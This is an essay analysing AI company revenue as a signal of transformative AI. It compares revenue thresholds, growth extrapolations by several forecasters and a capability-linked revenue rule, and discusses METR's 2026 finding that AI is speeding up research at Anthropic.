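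Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI is growth in world output of 20–30% a year, so the revenue threshold depends on how quickly AI adds value as well as how much it adds in total. To raise growth from 3% to 20%, AI would have to add 17% of world output in a single year, or about $20 trillion. If AI revenue tripled that year, two-thirds of it would be new, and the threshold would be $3 trillion if AI companies captured 10% of the value AI creates, or $30 trillion if they captured all of it. If revenue grew by only 30%, less than a quarter of it would be new, and the threshold at 10% capture would rise to almost $9 trillion. These thresholds are probably too low, because the calculation assumes that all the value AI creates appears in GDP.

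### High revenue without transformation

Revenue of $2 trillion could have a much less dramatic cause than the automation of all remote work. Epoch AI considered what would happen if AI made people 10% more productive at remote-compatible tasks and AI companies captured 10% of the gain:

$110 trillion × 20% × 10% × 10% = $220 billion a year

Generative AI had almost reached that level by August 2026. If AI companies captured all of the gain from the same 10% improvement, instead of a tenth of it, their revenue would be $2.2 trillion. A forecaster therefore can't tell from $2 trillion of revenue alone whether AI has replaced remote workers or has made them slightly faster while AI companies captured the full gain. Full capture is unlikely in a competitive market, but a 33% improvement with 30% capture gives almost the same revenue.

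Even $10 trillion in annual revenue might not require AI that can do everything. AI companies could sell excellent engineering, legal and medical advice while people still do skilled manual work. Skeptics of revenue thresholds guess that the world already spends around $10 trillion a year on such expertise. That guess looks high, since it is half of Erdil's figure for all pay for work that can be done remotely. AI companies would also have to collect nearly all of that money, which would require a monopoly or something close to one.

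Defenders of the $10 trillion threshold argue that AI could earn that much only by being useful in almost every industry, and that lacking any important skill would shut it out of some of them. Their case is much stronger if revenue rises quickly. Models only a little better than today's might conceivably reach $10 trillion after a decade or more, as businesses reorganize around them. Even if AI companies captured all the value their models created, that much revenue growth spread over fifteen years would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth in world output. There isn't time for that kind of reorganization before 2029, so $10 trillion by then would almost have to come from AI that can do existing jobs without it.

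AI companies can also take revenue from other businesses without adding to output. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to compete for advertising and shopping revenue that now goes to Google, Amazon and Meta. If an advertiser moves a dollar from Google to OpenAI, AI revenue rises by a dollar but the economy is no larger. This matters more for a revenue threshold of about $1 trillion than for one of $10 trillion, because the existing advertising market is far smaller than $10 trillion.

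### Transformation at modest revenue

AI companies may use their best systems themselves before they sell them. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) cites surveys in which Anthropic's employees put their coding uplift at 1.25x and then, seven months later, at 4x. The forecasters suspect that employees overestimate the uplift. Whatever its size, it helps Anthropic build its next model, and this internal use earns no revenue directly. If such systems automated AI research, the decisive change could come while revenue was still far below $2 trillion. The forecasters' revenue estimate for the Automated Coder depends on how closely sales follow capability.

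Companies also hold models back for safety reasons. In the same interview, Dylan Patel pointed to OpenAI's Astra, then unreleased, and to a model Anthropic was keeping internal. He argued that such delays stop revenue per megawatt from rising, because rivals catch up with the models on sale. OpenAI released Astra in September, so in that case the delay lasted months. A delay of a few months matters little to a forecast for 2035 but could matter a lot if AI research were speeding up quickly.

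Competition could keep revenue low even after AI has spread everywhere. If AI did all $20 trillion of remotable work at a cost of 2% of the workers' pay, and rivals pushed the price down to that cost, revenue would be $400 billion. Dylan Patel notes that anyone can rent chips, download a free Chinese model and sell access to it at a profit. But competition seems unlikely to keep revenue low for the next few years, because he also expects the leading companies to bid up the price of computing, perhaps to $25–50 million per megawatt. Even a company that sold at cost would then have to charge more.

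### How AI's share of GDP can fall while its output soars

A fall in prices can also shrink a whole sector's share of GDP. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, half do office work and half do on-site work such as building and nursing. Each worker produces one unit, which sells for $1, so each sector accounts for half of all spending. AI then makes office work 100 times as productive, and competition cuts the price of each unit of office work to one cent.

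How cheaper office work affects spending on it depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch towards whatever has become cheaper. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 100-fold fall in the price of office work relative to on-site work raises relative purchases of it only tenfold. About $9 of every $100 that people spend then goes to office work, but this buys 909 units, compared with 50 before. Output of office work has grown 18-fold, while its share of GDP has fallen from 50% to 9%.

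| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in office-work output | Office work's share of GDP afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18x | 9% |
| 1 | 100x | 50% |
| 2 | 198x | 99% |

In the first row, most office workers have moved to on-site jobs, and the economy has grown between twofold and tenfold, depending on whether statisticians value output at the new prices or the old ones. That would be transformative by most definitions if it happened quickly. But at those prices, AI companies would earn less than 10% of GDP even if they received every dollar spent on office work. Their share could be much higher before then. After only a fourfold fall in price, for example, office work would still account for a third of all spending. AI revenue could therefore rise at first, as AI took over work from people, and then fall as prices collapsed.

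*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews economic models in which the scarcer input holds back output. If an input is fixed in supply and machines cannot easily replace it, its share of income rises towards 100% as machines multiply. The paper puts today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at no more than 1. That estimate does not cover substitution between office and on-site work, but it suggests that the first row of the table is realistic.

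The argument for a falling AI share of income is much weaker once machines can do on-site work too. Trammell and Korinek define transformative AI as AI that makes capital such a close substitute for labor that capital alone can drive growth. Under that definition, workers' share of income falls towards zero and the owners of machines receive nearly everything else. Natural resources could still become the scarce input, but their share of income is now below 5% and is not rising noticeably. AI's share is therefore most likely to fall while AI has automated remote work but people still do on-site work such as building and nursing. Even after full automation, much of the income could go to the owners of chips, robots and land instead of AI companies.

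### Which thresholds are sufficient or necessary

If AI companies' revenue reaches $10 trillion or more within a few years, that is enough to show that AI is transformative. At $10 trillion, they would be collecting half of what the world now pays for work that can be done remotely, and ordinary adoption could not explain such fast growth. Reaching the $20 trillion or $24 trillion threshold would be even stronger evidence that AI has taken over a large part of the economy's work. None of these levels proves that world economic growth has reached 20% a year, because revenue could get there slowly.

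However, AI can transform the economy without its revenue reaching these high thresholds. AI companies would earn Erdil's $20 trillion only if they kept the full value of the work. If prices collapse, AI revenue may never reach 10% or 20% of world output, or may not stay there, so a forecaster who waits for those levels could miss a transformation that has already happened.

The best candidate for a minimum level of revenue that transformative AI would have to reach is about $600 billion a year, which is what AI companies would earn from automating all remotable work if they captured 3% of its value. *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* argues that AI as capable as human knowledge workers would quickly earn trillions, because companies could adopt it more easily than they could hire people, whose quality is hard to judge in advance. The essay put AI revenue four orders of magnitude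 below that level. Generative AI revenue is now about two orders of magnitude below Erdil's $20 trillion. The essay's reasoning is sound for AI that is sold freely, but $600 billion is a safer minimum because it allows for intense price competition. AI that is used only inside the companies that build it could be transformative at any level of revenue.

Annual revenue of $1.2 trillion or $2 trillion would not prove that AI is transformative, because AI could earn that much by making office workers moderately more productive. Strong competition could also keep revenue below both thresholds even after AI had automated all remote work. Still, $2 trillion is a fair central assumption for a forecast, provided the forecaster also reports when revenue would reach $10 trillion. It combines a reasonable estimate of the value of remote work with a capture rate that has some evidence behind it.

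## Forecasts that extend the curve directly

Four published projections extend AI revenue at a constant rate until it crosses a threshold. Their dates range from the end of 2026 to 2033. The table has five rows because one projection has two versions.

| Event | Starting revenue | Growth multiple | Revenue threshold | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI contributes a fifth of US GDP | $10 billion in the US, 2025 | 3x | $600 billion in the US | early 2029 |
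| AI does all remotable work, at 10% capture | $20 billion worldwide, 2025 | 3x | $2 trillion | late 2029 |
| AI does all remotable work, at full capture (Erdil) | Nvidia's, about $100 billion in 2024 | about 2x | $20 trillion | 2032–33 |
| AI matters more than people to AI research | Anthropic's, $10 billion at the end of 2025 | 10x | $100 billion to $10 trillion | end of 2026 to end of 2028 |
| AI revenue equals world output (You and Bye) | almost $200 billion, August 2026 | 3x | $118 trillion | mid-2032 |

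### A fifth of US GDP

In 2025, one of Erdil's critics asked when AI would contribute a fifth of US GDP, or about $6 trillion a year. The critic expected AI companies to earn about $20 billion that year, half of it in the United States, and took the 3x growth multiple from the previous two and a half years. At a capture rate of 10%, the threshold is $600 billion a year, and the time needed to reach it is:

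ln(600/10) / ln(3) = 4.09 / 1.10 = 3.7 years

If the count starts in mid-2025, US revenue would cross $600 billion in March 2029. The critic expected US GDP to grow by about 10% in the final year. A tripling contribution would bring 15% growth if all of it were new output, but some AI sales only replace other spending.

The critic was unsure of the capture rate and conceded that AI might add only three or five times its revenue to GDP, rather than ten. If it adds three times, the threshold rises to $2 trillion in US revenue and the projected date moves later, to spring 2030.

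The same critic also calculated a date for the automation of all remotable work. At 10% capture, the threshold is $2 trillion a year. Starting from $20 billion worldwide, revenue has to grow 100-fold, which takes 4.2 years and gives a date of September 2029. The two dates are only six months apart because $600 billion of US revenue corresponds to about $1.2 trillion worldwide, if the US keeps its half share.

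The starting figure was a good estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic went on to book a combined $17.7 billion in 2025. The growth multiple was supported by much less evidence, because the critic was extrapolating four more years from two and a half years of data.

### Nvidia and the pay for remote work

Erdil extrapolated Nvidia's revenue and estimated that it would reach $20 trillion, the total pay for work that can be done remotely, 7–8 years after April 2025. His numbers imply that revenue would double about once a year, since the world spent about $100 billion on Nvidia's chips in 2024 and reaching $20 trillion takes a 200-fold rise, or 7.6 doublings.

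He considers this path unrealistic because it allows for no slowdown. By early 2025, Nvidia's percentage growth was already slowing, because it had added about the same amount of annualized revenue, $20 billion, each quarter since the start of 2023. If it kept adding $80 billion a year, Nvidia would need 250 years to reach $20 trillion. He calls that "clearly too pessimistic" and prefers a path between the two, on which growth slows as revenue rises.

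### Tenfold growth at the leading company

The earliest dates come from a 2026 projection of Anthropic's revenue alone. Its author noted that this revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years and stood at roughly $10 billion at the end of 2025. At the same pace, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026, $1 trillion at the end of 2027 and $10 trillion at the end of 2028. The author expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive somewhere in that range. AGI here means the point at which AI research would slow down more without the AIs than without the human researchers. AI could reach that point well before it had automated all remote work.

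The author set the upper end at $10 trillion because a single company earning about a tenth of world output would imply an AI industry earning half of it or more. That multiple of at least five seems too high. In August 2026 Anthropic earned about a third of all generative AI revenue. At that share, $10 trillion in revenue for Anthropic would mean $30 trillion for the industry, or a quarter of world output. An industry that size would still be enormous, so the correction doesn't change the upper end.

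The lower end is much weaker. Critics object that Walmart takes in about $700 billion a year and Toyota about $330 billion, and neither is near AGI. Others reply that Walmart mostly captures spending that would have happened anyway, whereas AI companies sell something new. But the author started at $100 billion because AGI within the year seemed unlikely. Converting $100 billion back into a date, the end of 2026, just repeats that judgment about timing, so only the end of 2028 comes from the revenue curve.

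If Anthropic followed this projection while OpenAI, its main rival, followed the projections available at the time, OpenAI would earn about $250 billion a year at the end of 2027 and $800 billion at the end of 2028. Anthropic would then be earning more than twelve times as much. OpenAI could probably make more money by renting its computers to Anthropic than by running its own models on them.

### Six more triplings

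On You and Bye's six-year path to the size of the world economy, the leading AI companies would match the revenue of the largest technology companies within one to two years. In less than four years, the AI companies' annual revenue would equal the amount the world economy now grows in a year.

Their marker for August 2027 is combined annual revenue above $300 billion at OpenAI and Anthropic. They expect AI to become a trillion-dollar industry eventually if revenue and benchmark scores both grow quickly until then, even if models stop improving that month. This claim is far more modest than the six-year extrapolation, and a forecaster can check its premise within a year.

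### Why Erdil and his critic disagree

In the same year, Erdil and the critic who used a 10% capture rate each forecast when remotable work would be automated. They agreed that people earn about $20 trillion a year for this work, but their constant-growth dates differ by about three years. The next table combines each revenue series with each threshold.

| Revenue series | $2 trillion threshold | $20 trillion threshold |
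|---|---|---|
| AI companies, growing 3x a year | late 2029 | late 2031 |
| Nvidia, growing 2x a year | 2029 | 2032–33 |

With a $2 trillion threshold, the two series give almost the same date because Nvidia's much higher starting revenue offsets its slower growth. With a $20 trillion threshold, the slower growth puts Nvidia's date about a year later. The capture rate therefore accounts for most of the disagreement, and the choice of series matters only at the higher threshold.

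Erdil supports full capture partly by pointing to AI's low revenue per chip. His critics answer that this figure mainly reflects what chips cost to rent. He estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. That much computing power cost about $2 an hour, while American workers cost between $7 and $100 an hour. As long as anyone can rent chips at that price, competition should keep revenue per chip close to the rental price, however useful the AI is.

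The critics are right about what revenue per chip measures. If AI could do a $20-an-hour job with $2 of computing an hour, the capture rate would naturally be near 10%. But that price would not last if AI could replace remote workers generally. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-center chips supplied about as much computing as four million human brains. Employers would bid up the price of computing until it approached a worker's pay, or until factories had made many more chips. Full capture is therefore plausible for a time if AI becomes capable before chips become plentiful, and 10% is more plausible if chips become plentiful first.

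Erdil also saw no reason to expect revenue per chip to rise dramatically before AI had automated the economy, and would not have been surprised if it fell by 2030. But based on the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, Anthropic earned about three times as much revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2026 as it had a year earlier. Some of that increase may come from moving chips from research to serving paying customers. The figures also don't show whether the capture rate changed, because the value to customers may have tripled too.

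The two sides also disagree about whether growth could speed up. Many forecasts with short timelines rely on a "software-only singularity", in which AI takes over research on its own software and progress accelerates even without more chips. Erdil doubts this because researchers need computing power for experiments, and because a researcher's job is as messy as other remote jobs. He gives about a 10% chance that software progress speeds up tenfold for at least a few months at some point in the decade while the stock of computing power no more than doubles.

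His critics respond by imagining a world where everyone's brain runs 50 times slower and nobody is cleverer than today's median person. Technology would surely advance more slowly there, so faster and cleverer minds should speed it up. A defender of Erdil can reply that losing researchers hurts more than gaining them helps, because extra researchers soon run short of chips. The critics then ask why today's balance of researchers and chips should happen to be at the point where extra researchers stop helping. That is a fair question, but nobody has the data to answer it. The answer determines whether constant revenue growth is close to the fastest plausible path, as Erdil thinks, or near the middle of the plausible range.

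### How the paths compare with revenue since

The next table compares each path with the latest revenue. The last column gives the yearly growth multiple that revenue now needs to cross the threshold on the original date.

| Path | Revenue on the path | Actual revenue | Growth now needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of US GDP, early 2029 | $87 billion | $131 billion | 2.5x |
| Remotable work at 10% capture, late 2029 | $87 billion | $131 billion | 2.6x |
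| Nvidia at $20 trillion, 2032–33 | about $460 billion | $430 billion | 1.8x–2.0x |
| Anthropic at $10 trillion, end of 2028 | $68 billion | $81 billion | 9.2x |
| World output, mid-2032 | $132–138 billion | $131 billion | about 3x |

The Nvidia row uses annualized data-center sales for the quarter ending in late October 2026, and the other rows use run rates for the end of October. The rows for US GDP, remotable work and world output use the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, because no equally recent figure exists for the whole market.

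Revenue is well ahead of the critic's 3x path. Even if Anthropic's figure were 20% lower, to allow for the fees that cloud companies keep, the total would be about $115 billion. But at 3x growth, a 50% lead brings the date for remotable work forward by only four and a half months, from September 2029 to April 2029. Revenue still has to grow 15-fold to reach $2 trillion.

Anthropic is also ahead of the tenfold path, though its lead has been shrinking. At the end of July, its run rate was 70% above the path. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* puts it at about $71 billion at the end of September, 26% above the path, and a month later the lead was 19%. The run rate rose only 9% over August and September, then 14% in October alone, so a month or two of data can mislead in either direction. Two more months like October would take Anthropic to about $105 billion at the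 end of the year, just above the $100 billion on the path.

Anthropic's third-quarter pace of 4.7x a year is about half of what is now needed to reach $10 trillion by the end of 2028, and would bring it to that level in December 2029.

Nvidia's revenue has stayed close to the constant-growth path that Erdil thought unrealistic. The company reported $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier. Erdil's linear path has been much less accurate. Nvidia added $78 billion of annualized revenue in that quarter, almost four times the $20 billion on which he based the linear path.

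These results count against a very early slowdown. They are only weak evidence about the end points, because revenue can grow fast at first and still end up far below the forecast. Suppose revenue of $20 billion in 2025 grows 5x in the next year, then 2x, 1.5x and 1.25x. It reaches $100 billion in 2026 and $200 billion in 2027, ahead of the 3x path's $60 billion and $180 billion, so the 3x forecast would look too cautious in both years. By 2029 revenue is only $375 billion, while the 3x path has reached $1.6 trillion.

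### How much the forecasters trust the method

None of the forecasters treats constant growth as the most likely outcome. The forecaster who projected Anthropic's revenue was more confident in the range of $100 billion to $10 trillion than in almost any other way of anchoring a date for AGI, but was less sure of the growth rate. This forecaster expected the rate to fall, without knowing when, but could imagine it holding until AGI. You and Bye offer their figure of six years only to illustrate how fast revenue is growing now.

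Erdil's critic gave about a 35% chance that revenue would grow at least as fast as the trend until it reached a fifth of US GDP before 2030, and about a 30% chance that it would keep to the trend up to $2 trillion worldwide. A slowdown seemed more likely than steady or rising growth, though not overwhelmingly so, since the critic thought revenue was rising mostly because the technology kept improving. In the critic's view, extrapolating revenue mainly shows that dramatic change within four years is plausible, without showing that it is likelier than not, and someone who expects growth to slow could still put the date decades away.

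Erdil gives about a 30% chance that AI will automate all remote work within ten years, and his median is around 20 years. Another forecaster put the ten-year chance at 65–70% but still considered the two views fairly close. He thought they disagreed more about the next three years. He put the chance of AGI in that period at 25–30% and thought Erdil might put it very low.

Erdil bases his median on computing power as well as revenue. He calculates that if chips keep getting cheaper at the present rate, then in 20 years, spending $10 trillion a year on data centers would buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He considers this a reasonable default date for AI work to overtake human work in economic importance. The calculation is a loose check on the 20 years, because it assumes spending that he calls enormous and depends on his estimate of how much computing a brain does.

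Erdil's medians are also less exact than they look. In *disagreements on agi timelines*, a recorded conversation with the researcher Barnett, he says AI will be able to do any job that people could do remotely in perhaps 30 years. AI has to be able to do the work before it can take it over, so that date should come before full automation, yet it is ten years later than the median in his article.

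In the same conversation he describes how revenue changed his mind. In November 2023 he had guessed that the leading AI companies might earn $30 billion or $100 billion a year in ten years. By 2025 he expected this in 2028 or 2029, and he said that finding he had been too pessimistic about revenue growth was probably the most informative thing he had learned over the previous year. He learned less from the models' progress in mathematics, because mathematicians' work is a very small part of the economy. His forecast for AI that could do any remote job had moved from 40 years to 30. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion in August 2026, two years or more ahead of his revised guess.

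Barnett asked Erdil why he did not move straight to a much shorter forecast if every revision had shortened it. Erdil answered that he had not revised it often enough to be sure of a bias.

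## Forecasts that tie revenue to model capability

Extrapolating revenue over time alone gives the same date whether AI models are improving quickly or have stopped improving. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project tried to fix this by making revenue depend on model capability. It wanted to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive, meaning an AI that the leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

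They turned to revenue partly because their earlier method depended heavily on uncertain assumptions. It relied on time horizons, the length of coding task that an AI can complete, which the nonprofit METR measures. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, and forecasters disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the one parameter that controls this growth could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

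### The rule

In the revenue method, the leading AI developer's run rate grows exponentially with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single capability score for a model, which combines many benchmarks:

`R = R0 × 10^((ECI − E0)/15)`

`R0` is the leading developer's run rate today, `E0` is today's best ECI, and `R` is the run rate at some later ECI. The constant is 15 because revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15-point increase in ECI.

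In August the forecasters put the ECI at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Anthropic was then the leading developer, with a revenue run rate of $65 billion. The rule gives $650 billion at an ECI of 176, which the index would reach in twelve months. As long as the pace of progress stays the same, the rule is therefore equivalent to assuming that revenue grows 10x a year.

The forecasters expect Anthropic's tenfold growth to slow soon, and their median estimate of current growth is 5–7x a year. If capability rises 15 points a year, revenue grows tenfold every 18–21 points instead of every 15.

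To get a date, they also have to guess the leading developer's run rate when the Automated Coder arrives. The table shows how much the date changes across three illustrative guesses, starting from $65 billion in mid-August 2026.

| Run rate at the milestone | 10x a year | 7x a year | 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | April 2027 | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| $1 trillion | October 2027 | January 2028 | April 2028 |
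| $3 trillion | April 2028 | August 2028 | January 2029 |

A principled value for this threshold is hard to find. A comment on the group's *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) suggests watching for when AI coding revenue is about to pass the combined income of all software engineers. FutureSearch estimates that income at about $229 billion a year in the US alone, but the milestone would come at lower revenue if the capture rate were low.

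The forecasters' other results give a rough idea of the value they had in mind. A reader of the AI Futures Project's post copied a median date of October 2027 from the model's website, for the version that uses coding uplift (how much AI speeds up coding). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, said the revenue method gave basically the same answer. If Anthropic's run rate grew 5–7x a year until October 2027, it would reach about $430–630 billion. If Anthropic still had a third of the generative AI market, the whole market would be worth $1.3–1.9 trillion a year, not far below the $2 trillion threshold for automating all remotable work. Coding is only part of remotable work, so to reach this revenue, AI companies would have to either keep more than 10% of the value they create or earn much of their revenue from other uses.

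### What the rule adds and what it leaves out

AI Futures Project had previously extrapolated revenue over time. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) started from $20 billion a year and assumed 4.1x annual growth, which brings revenue to $100 trillion around the end of 2031. A chip shortage or a research breakthrough wouldn't change that date unless the forecaster picked a new growth rate.

Under the capability rule, a change in the pace of AI progress directly changes the forecast date. Revenue of $1 trillion corresponds to a capability level about 18 ECI points above August's. At 15 points a year, reaching it would take about 14 months. It would take 28 months if slower data-center construction halved the pace of progress, and seven if AI sped up AI research enough to double the pace.

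The rule also has no delay for adoption, so it probably overstates revenue whenever capabilities suddenly accelerate. If the ECI rose 30 points a year, Anthropic's revenue under the rule would grow 100-fold in twelve months, from $65 billion to $6.5 trillion. Customers could hardly find uses for new models and reorganize around them that quickly.

The forecasters name several other omissions, including the share of a company's computing power that serves customers and the profit margin on that service, both of which affect revenue. Suppose a company raises that share from 30% to 60%, and customers buy all of the extra capacity. Its revenue doubles without any improvement in its models, but the rule equates a doubling with a gain of 4.5 ECI points, or more than three months of progress. A company can do this only once or twice before it runs out of computing power to reassign.

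These factors may have had a large effect. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing rose about fivefold between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Better models surely explain some of that increase, because customers pay more for them, but a forecaster who attributes all of it to capability will overestimate the effect of the next 15 points.

The forecasters also concede that revenue might not be an exponential function of the ECI. OpenAI's early history suggests that revenue can jump. According to You and Bye, the company earned $28 million in 2022, reached $1 billion annualized in 2023 after ChatGPT came out, and grew 3x in 2024. To fit the rule, the ECI would have had to rise by about 23 points for the first increase and 7 for the second. You and Bye suggest that revenue surges when models become good enough for a new kind of product, and they think coding agents may have caused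 a similar surge in 2026. If so, the next 15 points could bring much more or much less than a tenfold rise, depending on whether they make another such product possible.

Readers of the AI Futures Project's post objected that sales can grow without better models, and that competition can hold revenue down while models improve. Both objections are sound. Sales growth without better models would make the Automated Coder seem closer than it is, and strong competition would make it seem further away.

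### Testing the rule on 2026

The highest ECI score rose about 12 points between December 2025 and September 2026. The rule therefore predicts that revenue grew by a factor of 10^(12/15), or 6.3. The table compares this with run rates at the end of each period. Its last column shows the rise in ECI points per tenfold rise in revenue.

| Series | December 2025 | September 2026 | Growth | Points per tenfold rise |
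|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $9 billion | $71 billion | 7.9x | 13 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $30 billion | $121 billion | 4.0x | 20 |
| Leading developer | $21 billion (OpenAI) | $71 billion (Anthropic) | 3.4x | 23 |
| OpenAI | $21 billion | $50 billion | 2.4x | 32 |

The rule underestimated Anthropic's growth and overestimated everyone else's. It is defined for the leading developer, and it predicted almost twice that developer's actual growth. In 2025 it again overestimated the leading developer's growth, predicting a tenfold increase in run rate when the actual increase was 3.8-fold. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold that year, close to the prediction.

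So the "tenfold per 15 points" rate seems specific to Anthropic, whose growth included gains in market share that it can't repeat. In the combined series, which largely excludes those gains, revenue has risen tenfold for every 20 points.

The forecasters' own adjustment performs better than the raw rule. Growth of 5–7x a year implies a 3.6- to 4.7-fold rise over 12 points. The combined total falls inside that range, and the leading developer falls just below it. This supports the adjustment only mildly, because the forecasters chose the 5–7x range in August, when they could already see most of the year's growth.

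Errors in the index also change the prediction. The rule predicts 4.6x growth if the true rise was 10 points and 8.6x if it was 14. That range includes Anthropic's result and nearly reaches the combined one.

Even a good fit between revenue and the ECI would be weak evidence that revenue depends on capability. Both the ECI and the logarithm of revenue have risen fairly steadily, so a curve based only on time would fit almost as well. To tell whether revenue follows capability or just time, forecasters need a period in which the pace of AI progress changes sharply while other conditions stay about the same.

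### How independent are the three methods?

In August, Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave basically the same answer "independently". He had guessed the parameters without first working out the dates they implied, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence.

The uplift method shows how much freedom those guesses allow. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that an uplift of 1x means no speed-up. Kokotajlo's medians were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months, and 20x at the Automated Coder:

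5 months × log2((20 − 1)/(2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

This simple version gives May 2028. The full model, which also accounts for AI speeding up its own development, gives October 2027. Based on a METR study, Kokotajlo considers 1.04x roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, and starting there would move the simple estimate to spring 2030. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which he derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would instead move it to November 2027. The time-horizon method's results vary even more, from 2028 to 2049.

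The three methods could have given dates many years apart, so their agreement is some evidence that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with one another. It is weaker evidence that the guesses are right, because he chose the parameters for all three methods and already had a view about when the Automated Coder would arrive. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, did look at results from the simple uplift model before setting his uplift parameters.

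The three methods also share most of their calculations. Each one helps set the capability level that an Automated Coder needs, and the same model then projects when AI will reach that level. If all three methods put the milestone 20 ECI points away, AI would reach it in 16 months at 15 points a year, or in under ten months at 25 points a year. An error in the estimated pace of progress would therefore shift all three dates together, so agreement between them would not reveal the error.

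The forecasters did not treat the agreement as decisive. Kokotajlo became only slightly more confident in the model's result. Lifland moved his own forecast later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too high and estimated 60% instead.

### The November update

Within three months, new evidence suggested that the shared estimate of the pace of progress was wrong. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It reviewed data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

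The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

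METR's estimate is uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3x to 3x and notes that progress may have been unusually slow in the years METR used for comparison. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the result varies from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

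Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, conclude from METR's report that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their August model, the most aggressive, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This milestone comes after the Automated Coder and is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Lifland's median forecast for it had been about 2030.

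Revenue played no visible part in this change. The simple methods in the update extrapolate other measures:

- **Research taste**, the ability to choose promising experiments, gives July or September 2027.
- **Self-reported labor uplift** gives mid-2028.
- **The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation** gives late 2027.
- **Research uplift per ECI point** gives July or December 2027.

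The forecasters also ran their existing model, with its parameter distributions unchanged, and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate. This gave a median of February 2027. Revenue may still have a small indirect influence, because one of the three methods behind the August forecast used it, but METR's report was the largest single reason for the new dates.

Some observers think the change went too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also argues that forecasters should have shortened their timelines months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster progress. His criticism also applies to the August forecast, because the acceleration had begun before the forecasters chose their parameters, and METR's report only added independent confirmation.

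That autumn, Anthropic's run rate was growing more slowly than in the spring, which would push a simple revenue extrapolation later, but the AI Futures Project moved its capability forecast earlier. If Anthropic's index had been rising by 15 points a year and that pace had then increased 1.9-fold, the tenfold rule would imply revenue growth of about 80x a year. By comparison, Anthropic's run rate grew at an annualized rate of 14x in the first ten months of 2026.

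The choice of index may explain part of this gap. Epoch AI's ECI rose about 16 points a year over the same period, close to its earlier pace, and implies growth of about 12x. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agentic tasks (those a model works through in many steps on its own), while mathematics counts for more at the top end of Epoch's. Anthropic's index may be better for predicting when AI will automate research, even if Epoch's has matched revenue more closely.

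Part of the gap also comes from unreleased models, which customers can't pay for. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including them raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7x to 1.9x. Even 1.7x would imply 50x annual revenue growth under the rule. If Anthropic sells models this good in 2027 and has enough computing power to serve them, its revenue growth should speed up again. If growth instead stayed near 3x, that would be strong evidence against the rule, even for Anthropic, whose record it has fitted best.

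## Base rates from fast-growing companies

The forecasts so far all start from AI's own record. A forecaster can also look at what happened to other companies that grew very fast. This gives a base rate, which is how often something happened in a comparable group of past cases. Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016) compiled such rates for the bank Credit Suisse because forecasters who know one case well tend to neglect them. *The Base Rate Book*, their report, describes an experiment in which private equity investors expected a return of almost 30% on a current deal but remembered similar past deals as returning about 20%. Given a chance to revise, over 80% of those who had expected more from the current deal lowered their estimate.

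### Precedents for OpenAI's growth

Epoch AI looked for precedents in October 2025. It had no comprehensive database of company revenue, so it asked three AI models for examples and checked some of the answers by hand. It kept mainly to US companies in the past fifty years and left out growth that came mostly from mergers. The search may have missed cases, so its counts are minimums.

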